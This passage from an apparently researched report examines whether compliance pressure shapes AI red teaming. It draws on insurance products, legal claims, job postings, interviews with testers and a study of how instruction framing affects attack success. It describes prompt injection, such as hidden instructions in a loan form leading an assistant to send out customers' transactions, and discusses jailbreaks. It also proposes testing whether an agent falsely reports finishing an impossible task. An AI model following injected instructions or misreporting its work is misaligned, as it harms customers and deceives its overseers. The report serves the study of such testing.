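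The most systematic evidence is about what insurers say they cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. Munich Re's public materials emphasise models whose performance declines over time. Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's market emphasise false statements and wider liability, while Coalition emphasises deepfakes and cyberattacks that use AI. Other insurers are adding exclusions for AI. The paper relies on public material, often marketing, and treats its count of covered risks as an upper limit. It does not measure what insurers would pay.

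These are mostly losses that a single client might suffer and claim for, so an insurer that wants red-team evidence about them will mainly ask for tests of security and of embarrassing or costly output. Insurers have few past AI losses from which to calculate a premium, so they could also use the results to set prices, as AIUC's founders described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. For pricing, the bank's 12% would be much more useful than its 98.5%.

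### Sellers' claims about the law

The EU's AI Act does not require automated red teaming for every high-risk system, though a salesperson might tell the bank it does. Article 15, which covers high-risk systems, mentions neither red teaming nor automation and does not apply yet. Article 55 requires adversarial testing from companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, and the bank only uses one. The bank's assistant may not be high-risk anyway, because it answers questions about fees, while the Act's high-risk group includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

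Most of the sellers' published claims are vaguer and harder to call false. Intertek offers to help companies secure their AI "while aligning with" ISO 42001 and the AI Act. A test can support alignment, but alignment with a law is not the same as compliance, which a regulator would judge on much more than a test.

According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for securing AI, requires security testing before release but only "encourages" the use of independent testers. HackerOne presents the standard as recognising the value of "external, adversarial testing like AI red teaming".

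OWASP's guide contains a similar overstatement, even though OWASP has no service to sell. It cites Microsoft's copyright commitment as an example of compulsory testing and quotes a statement that start-ups "are required to conduct Red Teaming exercises" on security, copyright and other harms. Microsoft's own conditions are narrower. They require tests for copied material, which customers may do through red teaming, systematic measurement or an equivalent method. Customers who don't want the copyright protection can skip the tests.

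The law firm blog InsureReinsure recommends adversarial testing to American insurers that use AI as a potentially valuable part of their governance, but notes that state guidance on AI "does not specifically mandate red teaming". This is a useful model for a sales pitch because it clearly separates advice from legal duty.

### The case for a narrow test

The bank left catastrophic misuse and misalignment out of its scope, and a deployer has good reasons to do that. It knows which data its assistant can reach, which promises would bind the bank, and which customers might be treated unfairly. It can also fix most of what it finds by changing the assistant's permissions, instructions or filters.

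A bank that deploys an AI model is badly placed to test the underlying model for biological weapons risk. It has no experts who could tell a working method from one that only sounds plausible, and it is unlikely to get the special access that Anthropic's biosecurity testers had in 2023. If the bank's contractor did extract something dangerous, the bank would have to store it safely and report it to the developer, since only the developer could retrain the model. Thousands of other deployers use the same model, so it makes more sense for the developer to test it thoroughly once than for each deployer to test it badly.

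Testing the model alone would not be enough for the bank either. AIUC argued that such a test can't establish whether a company properly controls the system it built around the model. The loan form with hidden instructions, for example, is dangerous because the assistant can access customers' transactions and send them elsewhere. AIUC proposed that model developers disclose more about their tests and that each deployer check its own system.

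This division of labour works only if the developer does its share of the testing. A bank could ask for the developer's results on weapons and loss of control, and treat a refusal as a finding. A company that changes the model also has more to test. For example, training an open-weight model further and running it without the developer's filters may weaken the safeguards that the developer tested.

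Misalignment is partly the bank's concern too. If the bank later lets an agent reconcile accounts overnight, its testers could make the task impossible, for example by removing a file, and see whether the agent reports that it didn't finish. They could compare that report with the log of the agent's actions, which AIUC considers more reliable than a model's own account of its reasoning. The bank wouldn't need a biologist or special access for this test, but it would have to include the test in the scope of the red teaming.

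## What do job advertisements show about who does the work?

Job advertisements are one of the few public records of what red teaming involves, because employers have to describe the job to hire someone for it. Researchers have counted postings that mention AI skills or responsible AI but have not sorted red-team jobs by the harms the testers look for. Individual advertisements contain more of this detail, though they cover only a few employers.

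### What the large datasets count

Employers in the G7 countries required AI skills in 28.5% of cybersecurity job postings between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier, according to the AI Workforce Consortium's report, Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* reports that the Consortium, which Cisco founded in 2024 with Google, IBM, Indeed, Microsoft and other companies, published the figures on 20 August 2026.

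Many of these employers want people who can use AI rather than test it. The Consortium looked separately at cybersecurity postings that involve AI agents and found that 55% listed Python automation, 46% listed prompt writing, and 27% listed AI red teaming. The 27% figure covers a single 12-month period, so it does not measure growth. The Consortium also did not divide it by type of harm, so a posting for a tester who hides instructions in emails would count the same as one for a tester who checks whether a model can write ransomware.

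The Consortium did connect one new job, the AI forensics expert, with regulation. These experts investigate AI systems after a failure or a legal challenge, and the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs they could use. But the Consortium found only 197 forensics postings in a year that asked for AI skills, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which include the logging requirement.

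Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, came closer to testing the effect of compliance in June 2025. It searched AI-related postings in 22 countries for terms such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety". The average share of postings with these terms rose from almost zero in 2019 to 0.9% in 2025. The share was 1.7% in the Netherlands, 1.2% in the UK and 1% in the US.

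Indeed then compared these shares with a measure of how strongly each country regulates AI. Onrec, a recruitment news site, reported a correlation of 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in regulation account for only about 4% of the variation between countries. The relationship should have been much stronger if companies hired for responsible AI mainly because their own country's laws required it.

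The result is weaker evidence against other forms of compliance demand. A company may have to satisfy a customer, an insurer or a foreign regulator, and a score for its own country's laws would not capture those demands. If all 22 countries went into the calculation, a correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 0.6. Indeed also described the Netherlands and Sweden as having limited regulation, although the EU's AI Act applies in both. Indeed's data ended in March 2025, before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

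American advertisements for privacy jobs mention foreign law. In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) analysed 1,143 US postings from the summer of 2025 and counted 594 references to the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, more than to any American law, including the health privacy law HIPAA (525). A comparison of hiring by country would attribute none of these jobs to Europe.

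Indeed suggested that companies might mention responsible AI to protect their reputation, or that multinationals might reuse the same advertisement in several countries. Both are plausible, but Indeed did not measure either. Legal pressure could explain its figures for occupations at least as easily. In the US, responsible-AI terms were most common in AI-related legal jobs, at 3.5%, compared with 2.3% in banking and finance. Lawyers and bankers have rules to follow, but they also have reputations to protect, so concern for reputation could explain these figures too.

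A law can also change advertisements without changing the jobs. Since the start of 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 staff to disclose in job postings whether they use AI to recruit or screen candidates. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of Ontario postings mentioning AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026, with increases in all 48 occupations that Indeed tracks. Large retailers put the same notices in their advertisements elsewhere, and the share in the rest of Canada rose from 4% to 12%, but almost none of either increase had to do with new AI work.

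The Consortium's figures for the G7 include Canada and rely on a similar keyword search, so the Ontario notices probably raised them slightly. The notices cannot account for most of the increase, because the Consortium's measure had already passed 25% in August 2025.

### Seven advertisements

The seven advertisements below come from an AI laboratory, a security vendor, a safety-focused firm, a bank, a contractor platform (two advertisements) and an unnamed employer. They are examples rather than a representative sample, and none comes from a consultancy.

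OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* is a cybersecurity job. The specialist will test how much the company's models could help real attackers and whether its safeguards can stop skilled ones. OpenAI wants someone who can tell a failed benchmark from a real danger by considering whether an attack is feasible and reliable, and what attackers can already do without the model. In 2022, OpenAI's testers made the same comparison between GPT-4 and a search engine. A smaller part of the job is testing for prompt injection and the hijacking of agents.

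Gray Swan, a security firm with about 50 staff, tests models for leading laboratories and sells protection to companies that deploy AI agents. The *Red Team Engineer* it is hiring will work for clients on "prompt injection, tool use, and agent exploitation". The company says it works to make future models "aligned with human values", but none of the engineer's listed duties involves checking whether a model has aims of its own.

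Trajectory Labs advertised for a head of evaluations on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, which lists jobs for people who want to work on what the board considers the world's most pressing problems. The board's AI-generated summary describes the job as leading prompt injection tests that frontier laboratories use in their safety work. This demand comes from AI developers, so at least some prompt injection tests exist for reasons other than satisfying an auditor.

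The bank's advertisement shows the clearest signs of compliance demand. JPMorgan Chase's *Lead Security Engineer* will attack generative AI and other machine learning systems and work with the bank's legal and risk staff. Experience with tools such as PyRIT is preferred. What appears to be a copy of the same advertisement on Teal, a job site, lists recommending modifications during periods of "regulatory change" among the duties. On another job board, JPMorgan Chase asks for "audit defensible methods". That phrase may be standard in the bank's advertisements for security jobs, in which case the bank required such methods of engineers long before it had an AI red team.

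Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI laboratories, advertises for an *AI Safety Red Teamer* to write prompts on misinformation, cybersecurity, biosecurity, fraud and political content. Its beginner's version, *AI Red Team* (2025), covers jailbreaks and exploits against models and agents, as well as bias, misinformation and misuse. A third advertisement, *AI Red Teamer (LLM Generalist)*, seeks someone to test for bias, false statements, harmful content and prompt injection.

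The table sorts the duties by the four families of risk. A dash means the duties described above do not clearly include that family, though the job might.

| Advertisement | Application security | Reputational and legal | Catastrophic misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompt injection, hijacked agents | — | Help with cyberattacks (main duty) | — |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection, attacks on agents and their tools | — | — | — |
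| Trajectory Labs | Prompt injection | — | — | — |
| JPMorgan Chase | Weaknesses in the bank's AI systems | Partly: work with legal and risk staff | — | — |
| Mercor, safety red teamer | — | Misinformation, fraud, political content | Biosecurity, cybersecurity | — |
| Mercor, beginner | Exploits against agents | Bias, misinformation | Partly: "misuse" | — |
| Unnamed employer | Prompt injection | Bias, false statements, harmful content | — | — |

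Application security appears in six of the seven advertisements, and misalignment appears in none. The skills follow a similar pattern. OpenAI wants depth in cybersecurity or model evaluation, and Gray Swan wants a background in security research or penetration testing. The unnamed employer's list includes content moderation and bias evaluation.

The word "biosecurity" in Mercor's advertisement is limited evidence that biosecurity specialists do the work. A contractor who writes prompts on five sensitive subjects can find that a model answers a question about pathogens, but probably can't judge how dangerous the answer is.

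Misalignment is absent partly because the sample includes only jobs with red teaming in the title or description. On the same page as the Trajectory Labs job, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed a research engineer for "Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear AI Safety" at Google DeepMind and a research scientist for "Control" at Apollo Research. AI control is the study of how to keep a system safe even if it is misaligned. Neither title includes "red team", so anyone who counted only red-team titles would miss both jobs and underestimate how much employers care about these risks. Yener and colleagues found the same problem in privacy work, where employers put technical duties into jobs with legal or compliance titles.

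### Employees, contractors and competitors

Employers offer very different terms for this work. OpenAI offers its specialist $198,000 to $320,000 a year plus equity. Gray Swan offers $110,000 to $185,000, with health insurance and 28 days of annual leave. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists the head of evaluations job at Trajectory Labs at $200,000 to $400,000. These jobs differ in seniority, so the salaries do not show which risks employers consider most important.

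Mercor pays its contract safety red teamers $70 to $84 an hour. At 40 hours a week all year, that would be about $146,000 to $175,000, close to Gray Swan's range. But a contractor cannot count on those hours. Mercor's *AI Red-Teamer* advertisement, now closed, directs applicants to a standing list that stays open "whether or not a matching project is running this week".

Contractors may also be several steps away from the company whose model they attack. Trajectory Labs' *AI Red Teamer* is a contractor who works at least 30 hours a week for an unnamed security start-up, testing other companies' models.

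Crowdworkers, like those Anthropic recruited in 2022, and people who compete for prizes have less job security than the contractors. Gray Swan runs a public arena in which red teamers attack models for cash. Its employees design the challenges, look for cheating and check that successful attacks are real. The firm favours job applicants who have experience as competitors. A person hired through one advertisement can therefore organise the work of many people who never answered one. The DEF CON competition also drew on thousands of volunteers.

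Red teaming can be hard on the people who do it. To find out whether a chatbot will encourage self-harm or help a child abuser, a tester may have to play the person asking, sometimes for hours. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares this work with similar professions and suggests ways to protect testers, such as a "de-roling" routine that helps them step out of character. It identifies insecure contracts, limited healthcare benefits and a lack of open discussion, possibly because of non-disclosure agreements, as obstacles to making the work safe. Because the paper draws on research into comparable jobs, it is better evidence that the hazard is real than of how many red teamers are affected.

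Mercor promised "wellness support" in its 2025 advertisement for beginners, so at least one contractor platform recognises the problem. The paper's recommendations go further and include ending the more precarious and decentralised forms of the work, which could make the testing more effective as well as safer. This is plausible because a contractor who moves on after a few weeks has little chance to learn how a system fails, or to find out whether anyone fixed it.

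Contract work may also affect what outsiders can learn about compliance. An employee who saw a company drop weapons as a test topic over two years could describe the change, if a non-disclosure agreement allowed it, but a contractor who spent three weeks writing prompts about bias would not know what the company had tested before.

### How to build the missing series

No public series appears to track red-team postings by type of harm. Researchers could build one, because the data and most of the methods already exist.

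The National Labor Exchange, an American collection of job postings, holds more than 173 million postings dating back to 2007. For *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks*, Meisenbacher and Norlander (2026) searched the 32 million from 2024 and 2025 for 590 AI keywords and found 5.58 million matching sentences. Some matches were false because words like "torch" can mean either a software library or a welder's tool. They kept only sentences from postings with at least three matches, which left 251,000 sentences, then used software to score how closely each one related to AI.

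A series on red teaming could adapt this in five steps:

1. Search the whole text of each posting from about 2021 onwards, using terms such as "adversarial testing", "jailbreak" and "dangerous capabilities" as well as "red team".
2. Remove duplicates, and remove ordinary security jobs that don't involve attacking AI.
3. Have two people independently sort a sample of the duties into the four families of risk, and check how often they agree.
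4. Record separately whether the employer mentions a law, an auditor, a customer's requirements or an insurer.
5. Use the sample to train and check software that sorts the rest.

The first step would have to keep more advertisements than Meisenbacher and Norlander's filter does. A compliance manager's advertisement might mention AI red teaming only once, so a rule requiring three AI terms could remove the jobs that matter to this question.

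*What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) coded 79 advertisements for AI ethicists by hand. After similar hand sorting, software could help separate real duties from passing mentions. Indeed Hiring Lab analysed the words around each mention of AI in several hundred thousand postings to distinguish employers who wanted someone to build AI from those who barely explained why they mentioned it. The same method could exclude notices like Ontario's.

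Duplicate advertisements would be hard to remove. The JPMorgan job appeared on several boards. Mercor's *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026) and *AI Red Team Specialist* have different titles but describe the same position in the same words. Official job categories don't help much either. Canada's government job bank filed Mercor's "AI Adversarial Specialist" job under *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026).

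The series would need to include the number of jobs as well as shares. Suppose employers posted 20 red-team jobs in 2022, of which 10 involved catastrophic misuse, and 400 in 2026, of which 40 did. The share involving catastrophic misuse would have fallen from 50% to 10%, which would seem to suggest a retreat from that work, even though the number of such jobs had quadrupled. Compliance might have added hundreds of jobs without taking anyone away from testing for catastrophic misuse. A fall in the number of catastrophic-misuse jobs, especially at companies that were hiring for other kinds of red teaming, would be much stronger evidence of displacement.

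Other researchers would have trouble checking the results, because the National Labor Exchange does not allow anyone to share the original text. Meisenbacher and Norlander faced the same problem, so they repeated their work on 1.5 million federal government postings that anyone can download. The postings they used are a poor substitute for studying red teaming, because they end in 2023, just as red teaming was entering policy, and exclude the private companies that compliance demand would affect most.

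Even a perfect series would count advertisements rather than work. An advertisement may attract nobody or, like Mercor's standing list, may not correspond to a vacancy. Yener and colleagues treat postings as signals of how organisations define a job, and note that employers may change their expectations during recruitment. Data from online postings also leave out jobs that employers fill in other ways, as Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) notes of its own figures. The data would miss a bank that gives red teaming to its existing security staff, or a laboratory that brings in biologists through personal contacts.

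That last omission matters because expert testing can be important without creating many jobs. Anthropic spent about 150 hours with biosecurity experts in 2023, which is about a month of one person's time and could easily not show up in job data. Advertisements also appear too early to show how a test plan later changes. A manager may remove biosecurity from the scope even when it is in the red teamer's job description, and interviews are a better way to learn about that.

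## Why would a compliance motive change what gets tested?

A company that tests an AI system for its own benefit wants to know what could go wrong. If a regulator, customer or insurer will ask about the test, the company also wants something to show them. This could change the testing in several steps. The company picks tests whose results an outsider will recognise, so the outsider's list of harms sets the scope of the testing. Testers then find problems mainly in the areas they were told to examine. If the budget is fixed, spending on these tests leaves less money to look for other problems. Each step is plausible, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

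### Ceremony, audit and the meaning of the law

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal plans and procedures that do little for their daily work because the outside world expects them to. A school with the expected procedures looks legitimate, which helps it keep its funding, but following them strictly could disrupt the teaching. The school therefore keeps the procedures on paper and lets its teachers carry on much as before. Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling. They expected such organisations to keep inspections superficial, because a close look would expose the gap between procedure and practice.

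Later researchers distinguished two kinds of decoupling, and *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) applies both to red teaming. The first separates policy from practice, as when a bank promises to red-team every chatbot but skips most of them. The second separates practice from the intended result. A bank might test every chatbot, but with prompts that would never reveal a serious fault. This second kind is a particular danger when nobody can easily measure whether an activity works. Organisations then tend to add procedures and keep reforming them, at the expense of their main goal.

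Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that red teams will have few staff and no power to delay a launch, but not which harms they will look for, because a company could test for insults and pathogens equally half-heartedly.

The accounting scholar Michael Power gave a reason why the choice of tests might change too. His book *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities in the 1980s and 1990s. An auditor can rarely judge a surgeon's work directly, so audits came to focus on whether the hospital had systems for checking itself. Organisations changed their work to leave records that an auditor could follow. Power thought that audit could fail either by leaving the real work untouched, as Meyer and Rowan would expect, or by letting its demands take over the work, which he called colonisation.

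Under colonisation, red teaming would shift towards tests that leave a tidy record. An auditor can easily file four hundred prompts and a pass rate, but may not be able to file a biologist's judgement after weeks of questioning a model. Of the three theories here, Power's comes closest to predicting a shift towards testing for embarrassing output, because software can count insults far more easily than it can assess instructions for growing a pathogen. But expert work can leave good records too. For example, an auditor could file a controlled study of novices working with and without a model, provided someone had funded it.

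Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, found that American employers' own compliance practices helped to define what civil rights law required of them. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it largely unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers set up anti-discrimination offices and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as good practice. Over time, judges came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made such procedures relevant to an affirmative defence against some claims of harassment by supervisors. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, note that the legal scholar Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy, and they suspect that it is starting to appear in work on responsible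 AI.

Edelman's account fits red teaming well in one respect. Laws and contracts use the term loosely, and vendors help write the guides that explain it. A judge deciding whether a company really red-teamed its product may well look at what other companies buy under that name. If most buy 400 prompts and a compliance pack, that could become the legal standard.

However, the outcome depends on who defines the vague term. Europe's Code of Practice defines it in terms of weapons and loss of control. Edelman's theory predicts that practice will settle around whatever the most influential interpreters recommend, which could include tests for catastrophic risk.

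### Testers with a list of banned words

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. Two interviews were pilots. Of the other 15 people, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for outside red-teaming firms and two worked on government projects.

Two of the testers described a direct link between compliance and what they tested. One worked for a social media platform whose AI system writes comments under users' posts. His team of four received a list of keywords, divided it up and monitored the system for those words. He said they discussed only the keywords and had no broader goal. The other, an outside expert, tested a chatbot the government had developed. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor online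 opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them.

In both cases, someone else's list of forbidden outputs determined what was tested. Testing against such a list is also extremely easy to audit, since anyone can check whether a word appears in a reply. But these lists reflect Chinese rules about online content, and a European regulator's list would look very different. Neither man described a wider test plan that the keywords had replaced.

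An engineer at an e-commerce company said her employer would not be the least compliant company in AI safety, but would "aim to be the second least". She said regulators were unlikely to single it out, and being the safest would make the product worse for customers. Ren and colleagues call this "organizational mediocracy", where a company deals with the worst cases to avoid punishment rather than aiming for safety itself.

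Her remark is at least as much about weak enforcement as about compliance. A company that aims for second-to-last place will probably do little testing of any kind. If regulators checked every company's work on weapons, a company with the same attitude might start doing minimal weapons testing.

Some testers went beyond what regulators would notice. One tester's team, working on an AI therapy product, arranged for a human counsellor to step in when a test user showed signs of distress. A product manager in children's education wanted his team to test for misleading answers, even though his company did not usually call such answers harmful.

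Much of the interference the testers described had nothing to do with regulation. Eleven people said red teaming came in after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release, when fixing a serious flaw is expensive. One outsourced tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team got into a weather prediction system through a back door and paused its sensors. The team had also produced fake disaster warnings, which the leadership at first thought might work as social media promotion. When the leadership realized how serious the flaw was, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

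These companies would have had a commercial reason to limit what their testers found even without any law. An outside requirement can help the testers in this situation, because whoever sets it is less likely than a red team to go easy on a product when a boss asks. A woman who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said its early results fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put a lot of pressure on the team.

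The testers' weak position fits Meyer and Rowan's prediction. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues found that red teamers in industry rarely decide alone what to test. They follow managers' checklists, take cues from developers or negotiate with clients.

Managers don't always want a checklist, though. One told testers to use their imaginations and avoid any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. This is almost the opposite of testing for an auditor, who would probably want the well-known attacks covered. Skipping those attacks can also leave gaps, since a documented attack may still work.

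The sample is weak evidence of how much testing for catastrophic risks takes place in China. Ren and colleagues recruited people with experience of harmful AI-generated content and left out two testers whose work did not concern harm to users. These criteria could easily have excluded biologists who test models for weapons risks. More than half of the participants also had less than a year's experience, so few of them could have compared their work before and after a new regulation.

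### Researchers who inherit their definitions of harm

Testing can become narrow even where compliance plays little part. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people, 15 of them PhD students, who build or reuse red-teaming datasets (collections of prompts meant to provoke bad output).

Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets and usually adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. One researcher built on BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories, and found that most of its more than 100 harmful actions were rewordings of one another. Another chose a dataset because earlier papers in his field had used it, which made his results easier to compare with theirs. Others had little choice, because few datasets existed when they began.

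Researchers who made their own datasets set their own limits on what to include. One team collected examples of social stigma by asking people and reading papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. A researcher who reused data favoured prompts about illegal acts over prompts about fake celebrity news because he considered illegal acts more serious.

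These choices came from convenience, academic habits and personal judgement, but they closely resemble the narrowing that critics blame on compliance. If a vendor's test pack covers the same few categories as everyone else's, its designers may have had auditors in mind or may have used a popular dataset.

Only one person in the study clearly connected the choice of tests to law. A PhD student in Spain assessed models against requirements in the EU's AI Act and set 22 categories of safety and bias risk before testing began. A researcher in South Korea instead collected real attempts to manipulate a chatbot, then sorted them into six kinds. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that categories chosen in advance keep a study aligned with its goals but can miss unexpected harms, while categories drawn from the data depend more on the researcher's interpretation. An auditor would probably prefer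 the student's approach, because it is easier to check whether the testers covered everything they planned.

The interviews also suggest why a test plan that covers weapons may still reveal little about catastrophic misuse. One researcher said that only a professional could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Another said that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", since a model may answer a question about bombs with instructions that would not work. Yet none of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming.

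The study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues can't show who sets the scope in companies, because only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to take part. They also excluded datasets about security exploits and code generation, so the interviews cover little of the application security work that companies buy.

### Does the wording of the instructions matter?

Compliance could influence results through the instructions testers receive. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian et al., 2026) measured how much instructions matter.

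A review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods found that 38 relied on people and 190 on automation. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including their length, the expertise they called for and whether they defined harm. Some were a single sentence, while others ran to more than 500 words. Two teams testing the same system for the same kind of harm could therefore have very different instructions.

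The researchers then ran a simulation in which an AI model played the red team:

1. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers. One was Anthropic's from 2022, and the others came from Meta, Gray Swan, the South Korean university KAIST and the UK's AI Security Institute.
2. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. This produced 45 versions.
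3. The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, followed each version to write 100 attack prompts, which an automated method then refined.
4. The researchers used the attacks on five models with downloadable weights, for a total of 22,500 attacks.
5. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the replies on a 10-point scale. A score of six or more counted as a successful attack.

20,812 results remained after removing cases in which a model failed to respond properly. Only the instructions and the target model varied, so a difference between two versions on the same target must come from the instructions or from chance.

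The three kinds of harm were physical, psychological and "autonomy harm". Autonomy harm means that people lose control over their own decisions or identity, not that AI systems act on their own. For physical harm, the least detailed instructions named only "physical harm", the middle level named loss of life, and the most detailed added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
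|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of attacks or harms | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of detail differed widely between harms, which the averages don't show. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions worked best, with a success rate of 22.7%. For physical harm, more detail lowered the success rate from 14.6% to 12.5%. The drop was steepest for GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded models, from 13.9% with the broad instruction to 5.3% with the one about ricin. The researchers think that naming such a severe harm triggered the model's refusals, while vaguer requests did not.

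This makes test reports hard to compare. A company that asks specifically about ricin could report fewer failures than one that asks about physical harm in general, even though it tested for something much worse.

The choice of harm affected attack success almost as much as the choice of target model. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change of harm changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Increases of that size would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red team's coverage is largely a design decision and that "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

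The evidence on length, examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on detail, because the researchers varied the kind of harm and the level of detail but only recorded the other features after the rewriting. Whether a version had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five original texts it came from. If the texts with examples were also better written in some other way, the apparent effect of the examples could be due to that instead. The result for definitions was also the weakest statistically, with a p-value of 0.042, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

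The attacker was a language model following instructions written for people. Human testers can get bored, ask what the organiser really wants, or ignore the instructions. The researchers repeated the simulation with a proprietary frontier model, first as the attacker and then as the target. The main patterns held both times, though more attacks succeeded when it was the attacker and fewer when it was the target.

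None of the 45 versions tested the effect of compliance. The experiment didn't compare a brief written for an auditor with one written for engineers, or tell the attacker what the results were for. If compliance changes the instructions, the results will probably change too, but we can't tell from this experiment in which direction. A compliance team might write careful definitions, which were associated with fewer successful attacks, but it might also supply worked examples, which were associated with more.

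A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two groups of human testers the same model, time and pay, but tell one group that its report was for a certificate and the other that its report was for the engineers who would fix the model. They could then compare which harms each group tried to provoke and how often it succeeded.

### The charge of "security theater"

The best-known accusation that red teaming is mostly for show comes from a 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues. They argued that using red teaming, as publicly defined, to quiet every regulatory concern about a model "verges on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. They allowed that companies might be doing effective work behind closed doors.

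They were mainly worried about what happens after a test. If a company doesn't have to report what it found or fixed, red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process" in which the company reassures people just by saying it took place. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because doing so would conflict with its interests. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend blocking a release, but they often have no power to block one.

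Companies and campaigners tried to influence the rules through public comments to NIST. NIST requested the comments in December 2023, after President Biden's executive order, and most came from individuals and civil society groups. Many individuals were angry about the use of artists' work to train AI and said little about testing. Some small companies sent what Feffer and colleagues describe as sales pitches for their own products.

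Larger companies wanted NIST to define red teaming more clearly. Google complained that people used the term as a catch-all, which was "confusing and potentially counter-productive". A company interested only in appearances would have had reason to keep the term vague, so this is some evidence that these companies wanted more than that. But a clear definition can also make it easier for a company to do only the minimum it requires.

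Companies and civil society groups disagreed most about the role of outsiders. Google wanted NIST to require or recommend external red teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and Feffer and colleagues note that it did not explain how to assess feasibility. Google also argued that companies need not publish many of the flaws they find unless users have to act or an attacker has already exploited the flaw and affected customers. Intel suggested starting with AI specialists and professional red teamers and bringing in experts from other fields as needed. Mozilla wanted independent audits and tools to help outside teams carry them out. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, wanted red teams to include experienced jailbreakers, experts in the relevant subjects and people who resembled a system's expected users.

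Edelman described this sort of process, in which companies help decide what will count as compliance. Some of the companies' positions would also have made it harder for outsiders to discover that a test was superficial. There are respectable reasons for those positions too, since publishing a flaw can help attackers and outside access can expose trade secrets. The comments show what each group wanted from NIST, but they don't show how well any company tested its models.

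Compliance demand can't explain the weaknesses that Feffer and colleagues found in their six case studies, because those exercises took place before any law required them. If some of that testing was for show, it was meant for the public, customers and politicians who might regulate later. The researchers also wanted more guidance and requirements from above. Edelman's work suggests that these would help only if someone checks whether the required procedure finds and fixes problems.

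In a 2025 paper, Majumdar and colleagues argue instead that AI red teaming focuses too narrowly on flaws in individual models and often neglects how a model interacts with users, other software and the organisation around it. They propose testing at two levels, with one team examining the model and a broader effort covering the system's entire life, from the first design decisions onwards.

This complaint differs from the suspected shift from catastrophic to reputational risks because it applies to tests for both kinds of risk. A contractor who gets insults out of a model and a biologist who gets a pathogen recipe out of it are both testing only the model. Majumdar and colleagues would also want someone to ask why the company released the model in that form and whether anyone would notice if a customer began misusing it.

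Compliance demand could even help with the problem Majumdar and colleagues identify. A bank that must show its customers a safe product has reason to test the whole assistant, including its access to accounts. Several comments to NIST asked for this kind of testing alongside tests of models. OpenAI, for example, said it red-teamed ChatGPT again when the interface changed, even if the underlying model had not. A company could meet compliance demand by testing its whole system more thoroughly while doing nothing about weapons or misalignment.

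### Regulation can also pay for testing

The best evidence in favour of compliance demand comes from the review by Deng and colleagues, which covers 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI in industry. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025 and include work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. More than 120 of them mention that companies gave such work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and deadlines that left time for only a superficial check.

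Regulation gave these practitioners an argument their managers would accept. They could present responsible AI as a condition for selling a product in a regulated market, not an ethical extra. Deng and colleagues call compliance a powerful lever for securing investment and cite 11 studies in support. The argument works especially well in companies whose legal and compliance departments already have influence and money.

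Customer demand can have a similar effect. In two of the studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it.

A law can influence companies before anyone enforces it. Many of the studies suggest that the prospect of regulation led companies to write internal policies, set aside resources and create specialist jobs.

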